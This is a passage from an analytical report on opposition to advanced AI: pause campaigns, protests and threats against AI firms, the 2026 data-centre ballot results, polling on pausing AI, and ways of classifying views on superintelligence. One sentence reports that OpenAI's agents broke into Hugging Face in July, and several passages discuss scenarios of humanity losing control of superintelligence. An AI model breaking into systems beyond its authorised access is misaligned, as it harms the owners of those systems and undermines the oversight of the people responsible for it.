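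Bannon's plan would make Sanders's harder to carry out. A treaty requires both countries to share evidence about the danger and admit each other's inspectors, which is difficult if they have cut off contact. Followers of both men could still support the same domestic law, such as one making companies liable for runaway systems. The alliance is therefore more useful for passing American laws than for reaching the international agreement that most plans for a ban need.

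*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. The Assembly may have had little influence on her, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown a few days earlier. House Speaker Mike Johnson, however, said that a moratorium would let China win.

### Protest inside and outside the law

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023, soon after the open letter that called for a six-month pause. Its volunteers hand out leaflets, write to politicians and hold demonstrations, and the organisers require them to obey the law. Most of the demonstrations have attracted dozens of people.

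One of PauseAI's more successful campaigns accused Google of breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they assess the dangers of their most advanced models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a safety report only some weeks later. PauseAI staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and in August 60 British politicians signed its letter making the accusation. Google maintained that it had kept its commitments. The letter was probably easier to support than a call for a pause, because politicians could sign it without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

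Stop AI's founders thought lawful protest was too weak. The group began in the San Francisco area in 2024, and its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices until police arrested them. Some planned to argue in court that their actions were necessary to prevent human extinction. Courts sometimes excuse a small crime that averts a greater harm. But a defendant usually has to show that the danger was immediate and that no legal alternative existed, and both are hard to show when nobody has built superhuman AI yet.

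In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that lasted about a month. He wanted the company to stop racing towards superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, began another outside Google DeepMind in London and stopped after about a week for medical reasons. He made a more modest demand, asking Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing more advanced models if the other leading companies did the same.

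Neither company agreed. At Davos the following January, Hassabis told an interviewer that he would favour a pause if everyone took part. This is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but nobody has shown that the strike influenced him. An executive risks little by making a conditional promise while rivals refuse to stop. But if several executives made the same promise, none could use the others' refusal as a reason to continue.

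### Does disruption help?

Disruptive protest attracts attention but often makes people dislike the protesters. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) called this the activist's dilemma. In their experiments, people who read about extreme tactics, such as blocking a motorway, identified less with the protesters and supported their movement less than people who read about milder protests. This held for several causes, even among some people who already sympathised with them.

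A radical group may still help a moderate one. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) told people about a movement with a moderate faction and a radical one. When the radicals used disruptive tactics, people supported the moderate faction more because it looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found signs of the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed more than 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else that month could explain part of the rise.

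These studies make it plausible that Stop AI's blockades help PauseAI, but only if people have heard of both groups and can tell them apart. Nearly everyone in Britain knew about Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth is over fifty years old. Someone who sees a blocked door at OpenAI and has never heard of PauseAI has no moderate group to compare with Stop AI, and may decide that people who worry about superintelligence are extremists. ControlAI has the most to lose from that reaction, since it depends on politicians agreeing to meet its staff.

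### Violence and threats

Theodore Kaczynski, whose account of people drifting into dependence on machines impressed Bill Joy, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. In a manifesto that *The Washington Post* printed in September 1995, he argued that people need goals that take real effort to achieve, and that industrial society leaves them with artificial ones. He also thought technology takes away freedom in steps that each look harmless. The car, for example, began as an option, but once towns spread out to suit drivers, many people had to drive. He concluded that reform was impossible and that the whole industrial system had to fall.

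Ted Kaczynski admitted in his manifesto that he had killed people to get his ideas noticed. This worked, since a newspaper published the manifesto after he offered to stop killing in return, but his brother recognised the writing and told the FBI. No government restricted technology because of him. The killings also didn't follow from his own theory that nobody controls the technological system, since such a system can replace anyone who works for it.

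The organised groups reject both his methods and his aim of ending industrial society, but AI companies have faced threats since 2025. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a threat it linked to a former member of Stop AI. Stop AI said he was a co-founder who had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. It said it had expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies.

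In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had then threatened OpenAI's headquarters. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had joined its public chat server but had no role in the organisation. The same month, somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres, with nothing in it about superintelligence.

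Critics of the safety movement say that predictions of extinction encourage such attacks, since a person who believes them might see violence as self-defence. The risk is real, but it doesn't make the predictions false, and people have to be able to discuss a danger to deal with it lawfully. The groups also have practical reasons to oppose violence. Several companies in several countries are building advanced AI, so hurting one executive wouldn't stop its development, and politicians would be less willing to meet campaigners afterwards.

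### Older opponents with other aims

Many people who oppose AI aren't thinking about the singularity. The original Luddites were English textile workers who had worked with machines all their lives. Between 1811 and 1816 they smashed new machines because employers were using them to cut wages and make inferior cloth. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

The neo-Luddites of the 1990s rejected far more technology than ControlAI, which praises specialised AI for advancing science and medicine. Neo-Luddites would oppose a superintelligence even if engineers proved it safe. In a 1990 manifesto, the psychologist Chellis Glendinning called for dismantling nuclear, chemical, genetic, television and computer technologies. In 1995 the writer Kirkpatrick Sale smashed a computer with a sledgehammer in front of a New York audience and bet $1,000 that industrial civilisation would collapse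 by 2020. The editor who judged the bet ruled that Sale had lost.

Trade unions and artists mostly bargain over how companies use AI and who gets paid. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate websites. The contract and the settlement weren't meant to slow the development of AI, and they didn't. A ban on superintelligence would do little for an illustrator, because existing systems can already take her work.

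Religious bodies tend to ask how AI affects human dignity. *Antiqua et Nova*, a document the Vatican published in January 2025, warns against treating AI as a person or as a substitute for God, but also welcomes many of its uses. Its position is compatible with either supporting or opposing a pause in AI development.

### What did voters reject in November 2026?

Residents who oppose data centres are by far the largest group to have organised against anything connected with AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided on dozens of local measures on data centres, but early reports disagreed about the results. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 33 of 45 restrictive measures had passed. That count was from early the next morning, when six more were on course to pass and five places hadn't reported any votes.

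The most reliable count comes from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference work on American elections. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 measures that day and in all six local votes earlier in the year. The one exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments. Sanders cited the combined figure of 46 of 47 in his Senate speech, but he spoke of communities rather than measures. The number of communities is smaller because Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four measures.

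In 13 of the 40 cases where voters favoured limits, they did so by defeating a proposal that would have helped or endorsed data centres. In the other 27, they approved a measure against data centres, but two of those measures were only statements of opinion. The election therefore produced 25 new legal restrictions, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones.

The margins averaged 49 percentage points, and opposition crossed party lines. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports that strongly Republican Edgewater, Florida, and strongly Democratic Alhambra, California, both voted for bans. In WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Isabel Nissley says voters feared higher electricity bills above all, and also mentioned noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept plans secret. In CNA's *AI data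 center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026), an organiser for Conserve Ohio, a campaign against data centres, also cited children's asthma. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the opposition to data centres as part of a long struggle by Black communities against polluting industry, and traces much of it to protests in Memphis over Musk's AI data centre.

None of these reasons involves superintelligence. The closest concern is about power. Alex Roark, who runs a technology policy group, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) that people weren't voting for or against AI but objected to a few people having so much influence over their lives. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But that was the lowest figure for any of the five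 issues in the poll, and the question combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many voters were worried about AI itself.

The wording of the measures also shows how little they have to do with superintelligence. Many forbid only data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, a limit meant to protect the electricity grid. If each Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a data centre just under the limit could run nearly 18,000 of them. At a realistic speed of about 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, they could match the computing used to train GPT-4 in about a month. That amount of computing is twice the threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, so a town could fully enforce its ban while companies there trained models that the bill's supporters want to stop.

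A resident and a PauseAI volunteer would also disagree about what counts as winning. If a developer moves its project from Ohio to another state, the resident has won but the volunteer has gained nothing. A data centre that generated its own power, made no noise and used hardly any water would satisfy many residents, but it would be just as useful for building a superintelligence.

Residents could still slow AI without intending to, if so many places refused data centres that companies ran out of good sites. That hadn't happened before the election. CNA reports that US data-centre capacity under construction, measured by expected power use, grew by 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026.

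## What does the general public think?

In the autumn of 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, about half wanted a pause, and very few wanted AI stopped completely. The pollsters asked different questions, which helps reconcile these results. The timing was also unusual, since Politico's pollsters began interviewing people on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

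### Five polls and five questions

Public First, a London research firm, ran a poll for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the American results. YouGov ran the survey behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the widest range of questions about danger. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report, gives more results from that poll, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives its dates and sample. Ipsos ran the remaining poll for Reuters.

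| Poll | Dates in 2026 | US adults | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Pause AI development or continue it? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Which of four policies comes closest to your view? | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, go faster 5% |
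| AP and NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Reuters and Ipsos | Autumn | 1,277 | Would a slowdown be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |

NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, while YouGov surveys volunteers and weights their answers to match the population. Random recruitment is the safer method, but the five results agree well enough that the choice of method can't explain much of the difference between them, and question wording explains more of it.

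Someone who says AI is developing too fast may not want anyone to slow it down. They might wish that schools would adapt sooner, for example, and still oppose a law against large training runs. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) says that 70 per cent of people under 30 think AI "should be slowed", but NORC found only that 70 per cent of them thought it was developing too fast.

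Politico's poll offered no option between a pause and carrying on, so people who wanted AI to advance a little more slowly had to pick one of those or say they didn't know. Quinnipiac's poll offered a slowdown, and more people chose it than chose to stop. Some of the 48 per cent who told Politico they wanted a pause would therefore probably accept a slowdown.

Politico's options also included reasons. According to Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian news site, the option to pause included the view that AI is already advanced enough, and the option to continue mentioned large benefits for humanity. A cancer patient who thinks today's AI is nowhere near good enough but fears the next generation would agree with half of each option.

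Support for a halt also seems to depend on its length. Hardly anyone in the CBS poll supported stopping AI "completely", which sounds permanent. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent chose a halt until someone had evaluated the systems' safety, which might take months or decades. Many people who would reject a permanent ban therefore seem willing to accept a halt that ends once a condition is met.

### What happens when the question mentions China?

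Most Americans in the CBS poll wanted AI to slow down, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. El Balad reports a similar result from Quinnipiac's poll, in which 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying in the lead and 69 per cent said it was important to compete with China. At least half of Quinnipiac's respondents must have given both answers.

These people may have consistent views. They may think the American lead is big enough to give up some of it for safety, or want both countries to slow down together. But they may also have agreed with two attractive statements without considering how the two fit together, and pollsters rarely ask a follow-up question that would distinguish these possibilities.

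Poll questions that force a choice give a better idea of what the public thinks. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording favoured caution, since few people like to call themselves careless. When Politico asked whether the United States should avoid falling behind even at some risk, almost half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters said yes.

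Nearly all these questions are about AI in general. Pollsters who ask about superintelligence often work for organisations that want to restrict it. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours strict rules, had YouGov survey 1,118 Americans. Vox reported that 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, and 67 per cent wanted to limit how powerful AI models could become even if American companies might fall behind China. Two years later the Future of Life Institute paid for Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds wanted a pause on superhuman AI until it was safe.

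Polls paid for by campaigners can still be accurate. Quinnipiac, which has no obvious stake in the matter, found that 86 per cent of its respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But campaigners choose which arguments people read before answering, so their results are weaker evidence of how people would vote after hearing both sides.

### How many people expect AI to destroy humanity?

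Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI range from about a quarter to about three-quarters. When Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. When Politico asked how big the risk was, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, for a total of 63 per cent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction.

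People can be concerned about something they think is improbable. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could truthfully tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned, tell Politico the risk was moderate, and tell Jain's pollsters extinction was unlikely. Neither "moderate" nor "significant" specifies a probability, so nobody knows whether Politico's respondents were thinking of 1 per cent or 30.

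The answers also reflect fears other than runaway AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS also found more concern about human misuse. Some people who fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of a terrorist using AI to engineer a virus, which wouldn't require a singularity or even much better AI than exists now.

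The 17 per cent who consider destruction almost certain would amount to about 45 million American adults. That is hard to believe, partly because so few people behave as though they expected destruction. Online surveys tend to exaggerate rare and extreme opinions, since some respondents click carelessly or for fun. The Pew Research Center once asked volunteers in an online survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 per cent of those under 30 said yes. Careless clicking could easily account for a good part of the 17 per cent, though it can't explain the 63 per cent.

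Not everyone who sees a real danger wants a pause. In Politico's poll, 63 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk and 48 per cent favoured a pause, so at least 15 per cent saw the risk but didn't choose a pause. They may think a pause wouldn't work, that China would ignore it, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

### Do people care enough to act on it?

Support is highest when a survey only asks people to agree with a statement. It is lower when they have to rank issues, because moving one up pushes another down, and lower still when they have to act, which takes time or money.

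In Jain's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. While 25 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name AI as a top issue, only about 2 per cent did both. Roughly one in 14 of the people who consider extinction likely therefore named AI, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Rounding could widen this small gap or remove it. Either way, believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have almost no effect on whether a person treats AI as a political priority.

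Jain's title goes too far in saying these voters "don't care". The question about extinction gave no date, and someone who expects it in 300 years has good reason to put the price of food first. Others may feel powerless or see no candidate who offers to act on it. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported the same low ranking just before the November elections. The NBC exit poll let people call every issue important, so its higher figure doesn't contradict the low ranking.

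### Republicans and Democrats

In the AP's poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote and found a smaller gap, with 58 per cent of Democratic voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters in favour of a pause. Among Trump voters, 40 per cent wanted development to continue, so the group was almost evenly split on a pause, which Trump has flatly rejected.

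Republicans and Democrats differ less about how dangerous AI is than about what to do about it. Seventeen per cent of each party told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. About 8 in 10 Americans told the AP that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and the share was similar in both parties. The Los Angeles Times reports that Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more to the environment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65 per cent of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

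The partisan gap over speed may be new. In YouGov's (2026) poll for *The Economist*, conducted from 29 May to 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Republicans may have changed their minds because Trump opposed a slowdown in September, which would explain the 22-point gap in the AP's poll. But the two polls used different samples and slightly different wording, and CBS reported in mid-September that opinions didn't closely follow party. The same pollster would have to repeat the same question to settle whether the gap is new.

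Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. Only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI. About half of party supporters thought their own party was better on AI, a low share for people judging their own side.

Many people have no firm view. In Politico's poll, 22 per cent of the whole sample said they didn't know whether to pause, compared with 13 per cent of Democratic voters and 16 per cent of Trump voters. People who voted for neither candidate, many of whom presumably didn't vote at all, must therefore have been unsure much more often. Politicians hear less from these people, although a campaign might find them easier to persuade.

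### Are young people more worried?

American polls differ on whether younger or older people are more likely to think AI is developing too fast. In the AP's poll, 70 per cent of people under 30 said it was, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say so.

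The AP's ten-point gap is only modest evidence of a real difference, because chance alone could produce a gap of up to about eight points if about a fifth of the sample was under 30 and three in ten were 60 or over. Also, the Fox question was about how fast people are using AI, which may bother a retired person who keeps reaching chatbots when calling customer service more than it bothers a student.

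Young people are clearly gloomier than older people on a different question, how AI will affect the United States over the next ten years. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked this in February and March, 53 per cent of adults under 30 expected a negative effect and 9 per cent a positive one, compared with 32 and 21 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Only 222 young adults took part, but a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

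Unfamiliarity seems to explain only part of people's fear of AI. In the same survey, 34 per cent of heavy users expected a negative effect, compared with 46 per cent of people who never used AI. But heavy users were still more negative than positive, and young people, who tend to use AI most, were the most pessimistic age group. Familiarity may reduce fear of the tool without making young people more hopeful about the job market they are about to enter. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

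Sex divides opinion more consistently than age does. In the Fox poll, women were more likely than men to say AI is progressing too fast. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, a commentary on a survey of nine European countries, reports that men were more positive than women in all nine.

### Other countries

Public First asked Politico's questions of more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Irtafax reports that support for a pause ranged from 45.1 to 50.8 per cent and support for continuing from 30.6 to 39.8 per cent. Between 55 and 65 per cent in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22 and 33 per cent saw a very low risk or none.

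Support for a pause is too similar to tell apart in most of the six countries, since two samples of this size can differ by about three points by chance. Americans differ mainly at the extreme, with 17 per cent thinking destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12 per cent across all six countries. They were also more politically divided over the pause. Although an American company leads the race and an American president has taken a side on it, overall support for a pause is about the same in the United States as in Spain. The European survey that Social Europe discusses likewise found people who use AI, see its benefits and want rules rather than bans.

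All six countries are rich Western democracies. One of the few recent polls from elsewhere is Russian. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,800 adults, taken from 3 to 6 November, which asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Eighteen per cent said definitely justified, 41 per cent somewhat justified, and 31 per cent exaggerated. (The newspaper says that more than 60 per cent called the fears justified, but its figures add up to 59.) Older Russians were more likely to think the fears justified, the reverse of the age pattern in the AP's poll. Sixty-eight per cent of those over 60 thought so, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30.

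The evidence for China is older and less direct. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and connected than the population, and people in China may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Censorship probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, though. South Korea is a democracy, and in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, just 16 per cent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 per cent of Americans.

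People can like AI products and still fear superintelligence, so these figures don't show that Chinese or Korean people would oppose a pause. They do suggest that a campaign based on general dislike of AI would find much less support in East Asia.

### Is opinion changing?

Small changes in wording can move an answer by 20 points, so only questions repeated in the same words can show a trend. Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and was still 50 per cent in 2025.

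Quinnipiac's repeated question shows a second rise. In April 2025, 44 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the figure had reached 55 per cent by March 2026. In September it was 53 per cent, a change within the margin of error.

Surprisingly, Quinnipiac's figure had stopped rising before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown in September. Perhaps AI's effects on work and schools had already put off the people who were going to be put off. The question is also about daily life, and someone could become far more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily life worse. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better guide, but Quinnipiac needs to ask it again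 to measure any change.

The share of Americans who use AI for research rose from 37 to 51 per cent over a year in which their opinion of it fell, according to the March release of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They now rate its abilities more highly, however. Gallup (2026) found that the share who say AI drives worse than a person had fallen by seven points since 2023, and the share who say it gives worse financial advice had fallen by six. So the public's growing pessimism doesn't come from thinking that AI is useless.

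### How does the public divide among the four stances?

No poll sorts people into skeptics, accelerationists, passive watchers and relinquishment advocates, so any estimate has to combine answers from different surveys. The figures below are rough guesses for American adults. They don't add up to 100 per cent, because many passive watchers would also like someone else to stop AI.

| Stance | Closest evidence | Rough share |
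|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Most people in Bryson Gillette's survey expected superhuman AI | Under half, possibly far under |
| Accelerationist | 5% want AI to go faster, and 8% say it is developing too slowly | About 5% |
| Passive watcher | Most expect superhuman AI, but only 6% of voters rank AI in their top two issues | Half or more |
| Relinquishment advocate | 30% would stop until safety can be evaluated, but very few would stop completely | A few per cent for good, about 30% for now |

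The figure for accelerationists is the most reliable, because several pollsters have found that very few people want AI to develop faster. It may still be too high, since someone who says AI is developing too slowly may just want a better phone assistant and may never have heard of the singularity. If accelerationists included everyone content with the present pace, they would make up between a fifth and a third of the public.

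Skeptics are the hardest group to count. In a YouGov survey in spring 2026, 38 per cent of Americans described themselves as skeptical about advances in AI, but people could choose several words, and 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned". Someone skeptical in this everyday sense may distrust the companies or dislike the results without doubting that superhuman AI is coming. The people who told Politico that extinction was very unlikely aren't necessarily skeptics either, since they may expect the singularity and look forward to it, as Kurzweil does.

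Most people who want to stop or slow AI are probably also passive watchers. Tens of millions of Americans say they want development to stop until someone has checked that it is safe, but PauseAI's demonstrations mostly attract dozens. Pollsters could measure how many people act on their views by asking the same respondents whether they expect AI to surpass humans, by what year, and what, if anything, they have done about it.

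## How well do the categories fit real people?

The four categories fit poll answers better than they fit people who have thought about AI for years. One person may expect the singularity, hope for it, fear it and work for a company trying to bring it about. Several writers have proposed other categories, which differ mainly because the writers started from different questions.

### Five other classifications

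In *Radical Evolution* (2005), the journalist Joel Garreau described three futures. In Heaven, which he associated with Ray Kurzweil, technology defeats disease and poverty. In Hell, which he associated with Bill Joy, it gets out of control and may wipe people out. In Prevail, an idea he took from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, technology doesn't determine the outcome, and people muddle through by finding new ways to cooperate. Despite their opposite outlooks, Kurzweil and Joy both thought, unlike Lanier, that the technology, once built, would largely determine what happened next.

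In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines of godlike intelligence. Cosmists would want to build them and Terrans would want to stop them, leading to a war that would kill billions. A third group, the Cyborgists, would want to become artilects themselves. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists even though he thought artilects might exterminate humanity. Like Richard Sutton, he shows that a person can want superhuman AI without expecting it to be good for humans.

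In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini classify people by whether they think AI will transform society, leaving aside whether it will be good or bad. They call those who think so "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and they divide each camp into strong and weak by how certain its members claim to be. Vinge and Kurzweil are strong transformationalists because they think the change is inevitable. Bostrom is a weak one because he thinks it likely if technology keeps advancing and superintelligence proves feasible. The difference matters in practice because a strong transformationalist has no reason to prepare for a world in which AI stalls. As an early example of overconfidence, Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from coal production in 1904 and later predicted that progress would become "a straight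 line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev divide people by the risks they see. They compare one text from each of three groups: MIRI's account of extinction risk, Marc Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is known for its work on present harms such as racial bias. DAIR's researchers don't fit neatly into any of the four stances. They dismiss talk of a future superintelligence, as skeptics do, but they also defend people's right to refuse a harmful technology that engineers know how to build. Someone can therefore favour a kind of relinquishment without believing in the singularity. Oldenburg and Papyshev present their comparison as a snapshot, and one text can't represent a whole movement. Among accelerationists, Andreessen promised people abundance, while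 Nick Land expected nothing human to survive.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts by what they expect AI to do. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first can disarm every rival. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and probably dies out. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work but leaves countries and economies recognisable. Believers in the first two doctrines agree about how powerful AI will become but disagree about whether its builders will learn to control it in time. That disagreement explains how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Eliezer Yudkowsky can both think everything depends on superintelligence but want opposite policies.

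Two of the four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the other two work for Conjecture, an AI company whose leaders have campaigned for similar limits. Their classification suits that cause. Both of its doctrines for people who expect superintelligence make it sound frightening, although some believers in dominance hope that a coalition of democracies would win and use its lead to spread reform. The classification has no separate doctrine for people who, like Kurzweil, expect superintelligence to make nearly everyone better off.

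| Scheme | Question that divides people | Who fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Garreau | How will radical technology turn out for people? | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow and fairly ordinary change |
| De Garis | Should people build godlike machines? | Skeptics, who think nobody is about to build one |
| Fisher and Severini | Will AI transform society? | Andreessen and Yudkowsky, who land in the same camp |
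| Oldenburg and Papyshev | What kind of danger does AI pose? | Dario Amodei, who shares some of MIRI's fears but builds AI |
| Amadori and colleagues | How powerful will AI become, and can its builders control it? | Sutton, who expects AI to take power and welcomes it |

None of the five classifications has a category for passive watchers, who may make up half the American public. Most of these writers were classifying arguments, and passive watchers rarely publish arguments.

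### Yudkowsky and LeCun

As a young man, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He abandoned that assumption in the early 2000s, and over the next two decades he lost hope that anyone would make superintelligence safe in time. His values changed much less. He is still a transhumanist who wants people to live far longer and become more intelligent, and he thinks a good superintelligence is possible in principle.

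"Relinquishment advocate" describes what Yudkowsky wants done now, though he would have no reason to oppose a safe superintelligence. The label also covers neo-Luddites such as Kirkpatrick Sale, who would reject even a safe one.

Yann LeCun counts as a skeptic because he doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI. But skeptics typically think there is nothing to steer yet, and LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that is trying to build an alternative to them. If he is right about the methods and his company succeeds, he will have done more to bring about superhuman AI than most accelerationists. He isn't worried about the result. Amadori and colleagues cite a list that puts his estimate of the chance of extinction at zero, compared with more than 95 per cent for Yudkowsky and 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei.

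Gary Marcus shares many of LeCun's doubts about language models but wants strict regulation of AI, while LeCun has opposed limits on research. Skepticism is therefore a poor predictor of which laws someone would support.

### Employees who want limits on their own industry

The hardest people to classify are those who build advanced AI and ask for limits on it. More than a thousand of them signed the open letter of July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list from 28 July, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,350, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. The signatories wanted governments to prepare ways to slow or stop AI development, but they didn't have to agree on when to use them. An accelerationist who wanted insurance could sign, and so could someone who would have stopped development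 that day.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and announced on 8 September that he was leaving because he didn't want to contribute to the race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to act as people intend), posted in support of him while still working there.

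The four stances describe what a person wants society to do, so they don't distinguish between two safety researchers who agree about the danger but disagree about whether to work at an AI company. One may stay in the hope of making the company's models less dangerous. The other may leave because they think safety work there mainly helps the company keep racing.

### A chief scientist who wants slowdowns

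Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the builder's dilemma in *An Alien Mind* (2026), two days before Coxon resigned. He wrote that he strongly expects the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that he fears nobody is ready for the consequences. He said OpenAI concentrates on self-improving AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but he didn't think researchers should collectively speed up this work greatly, especially in the short term.

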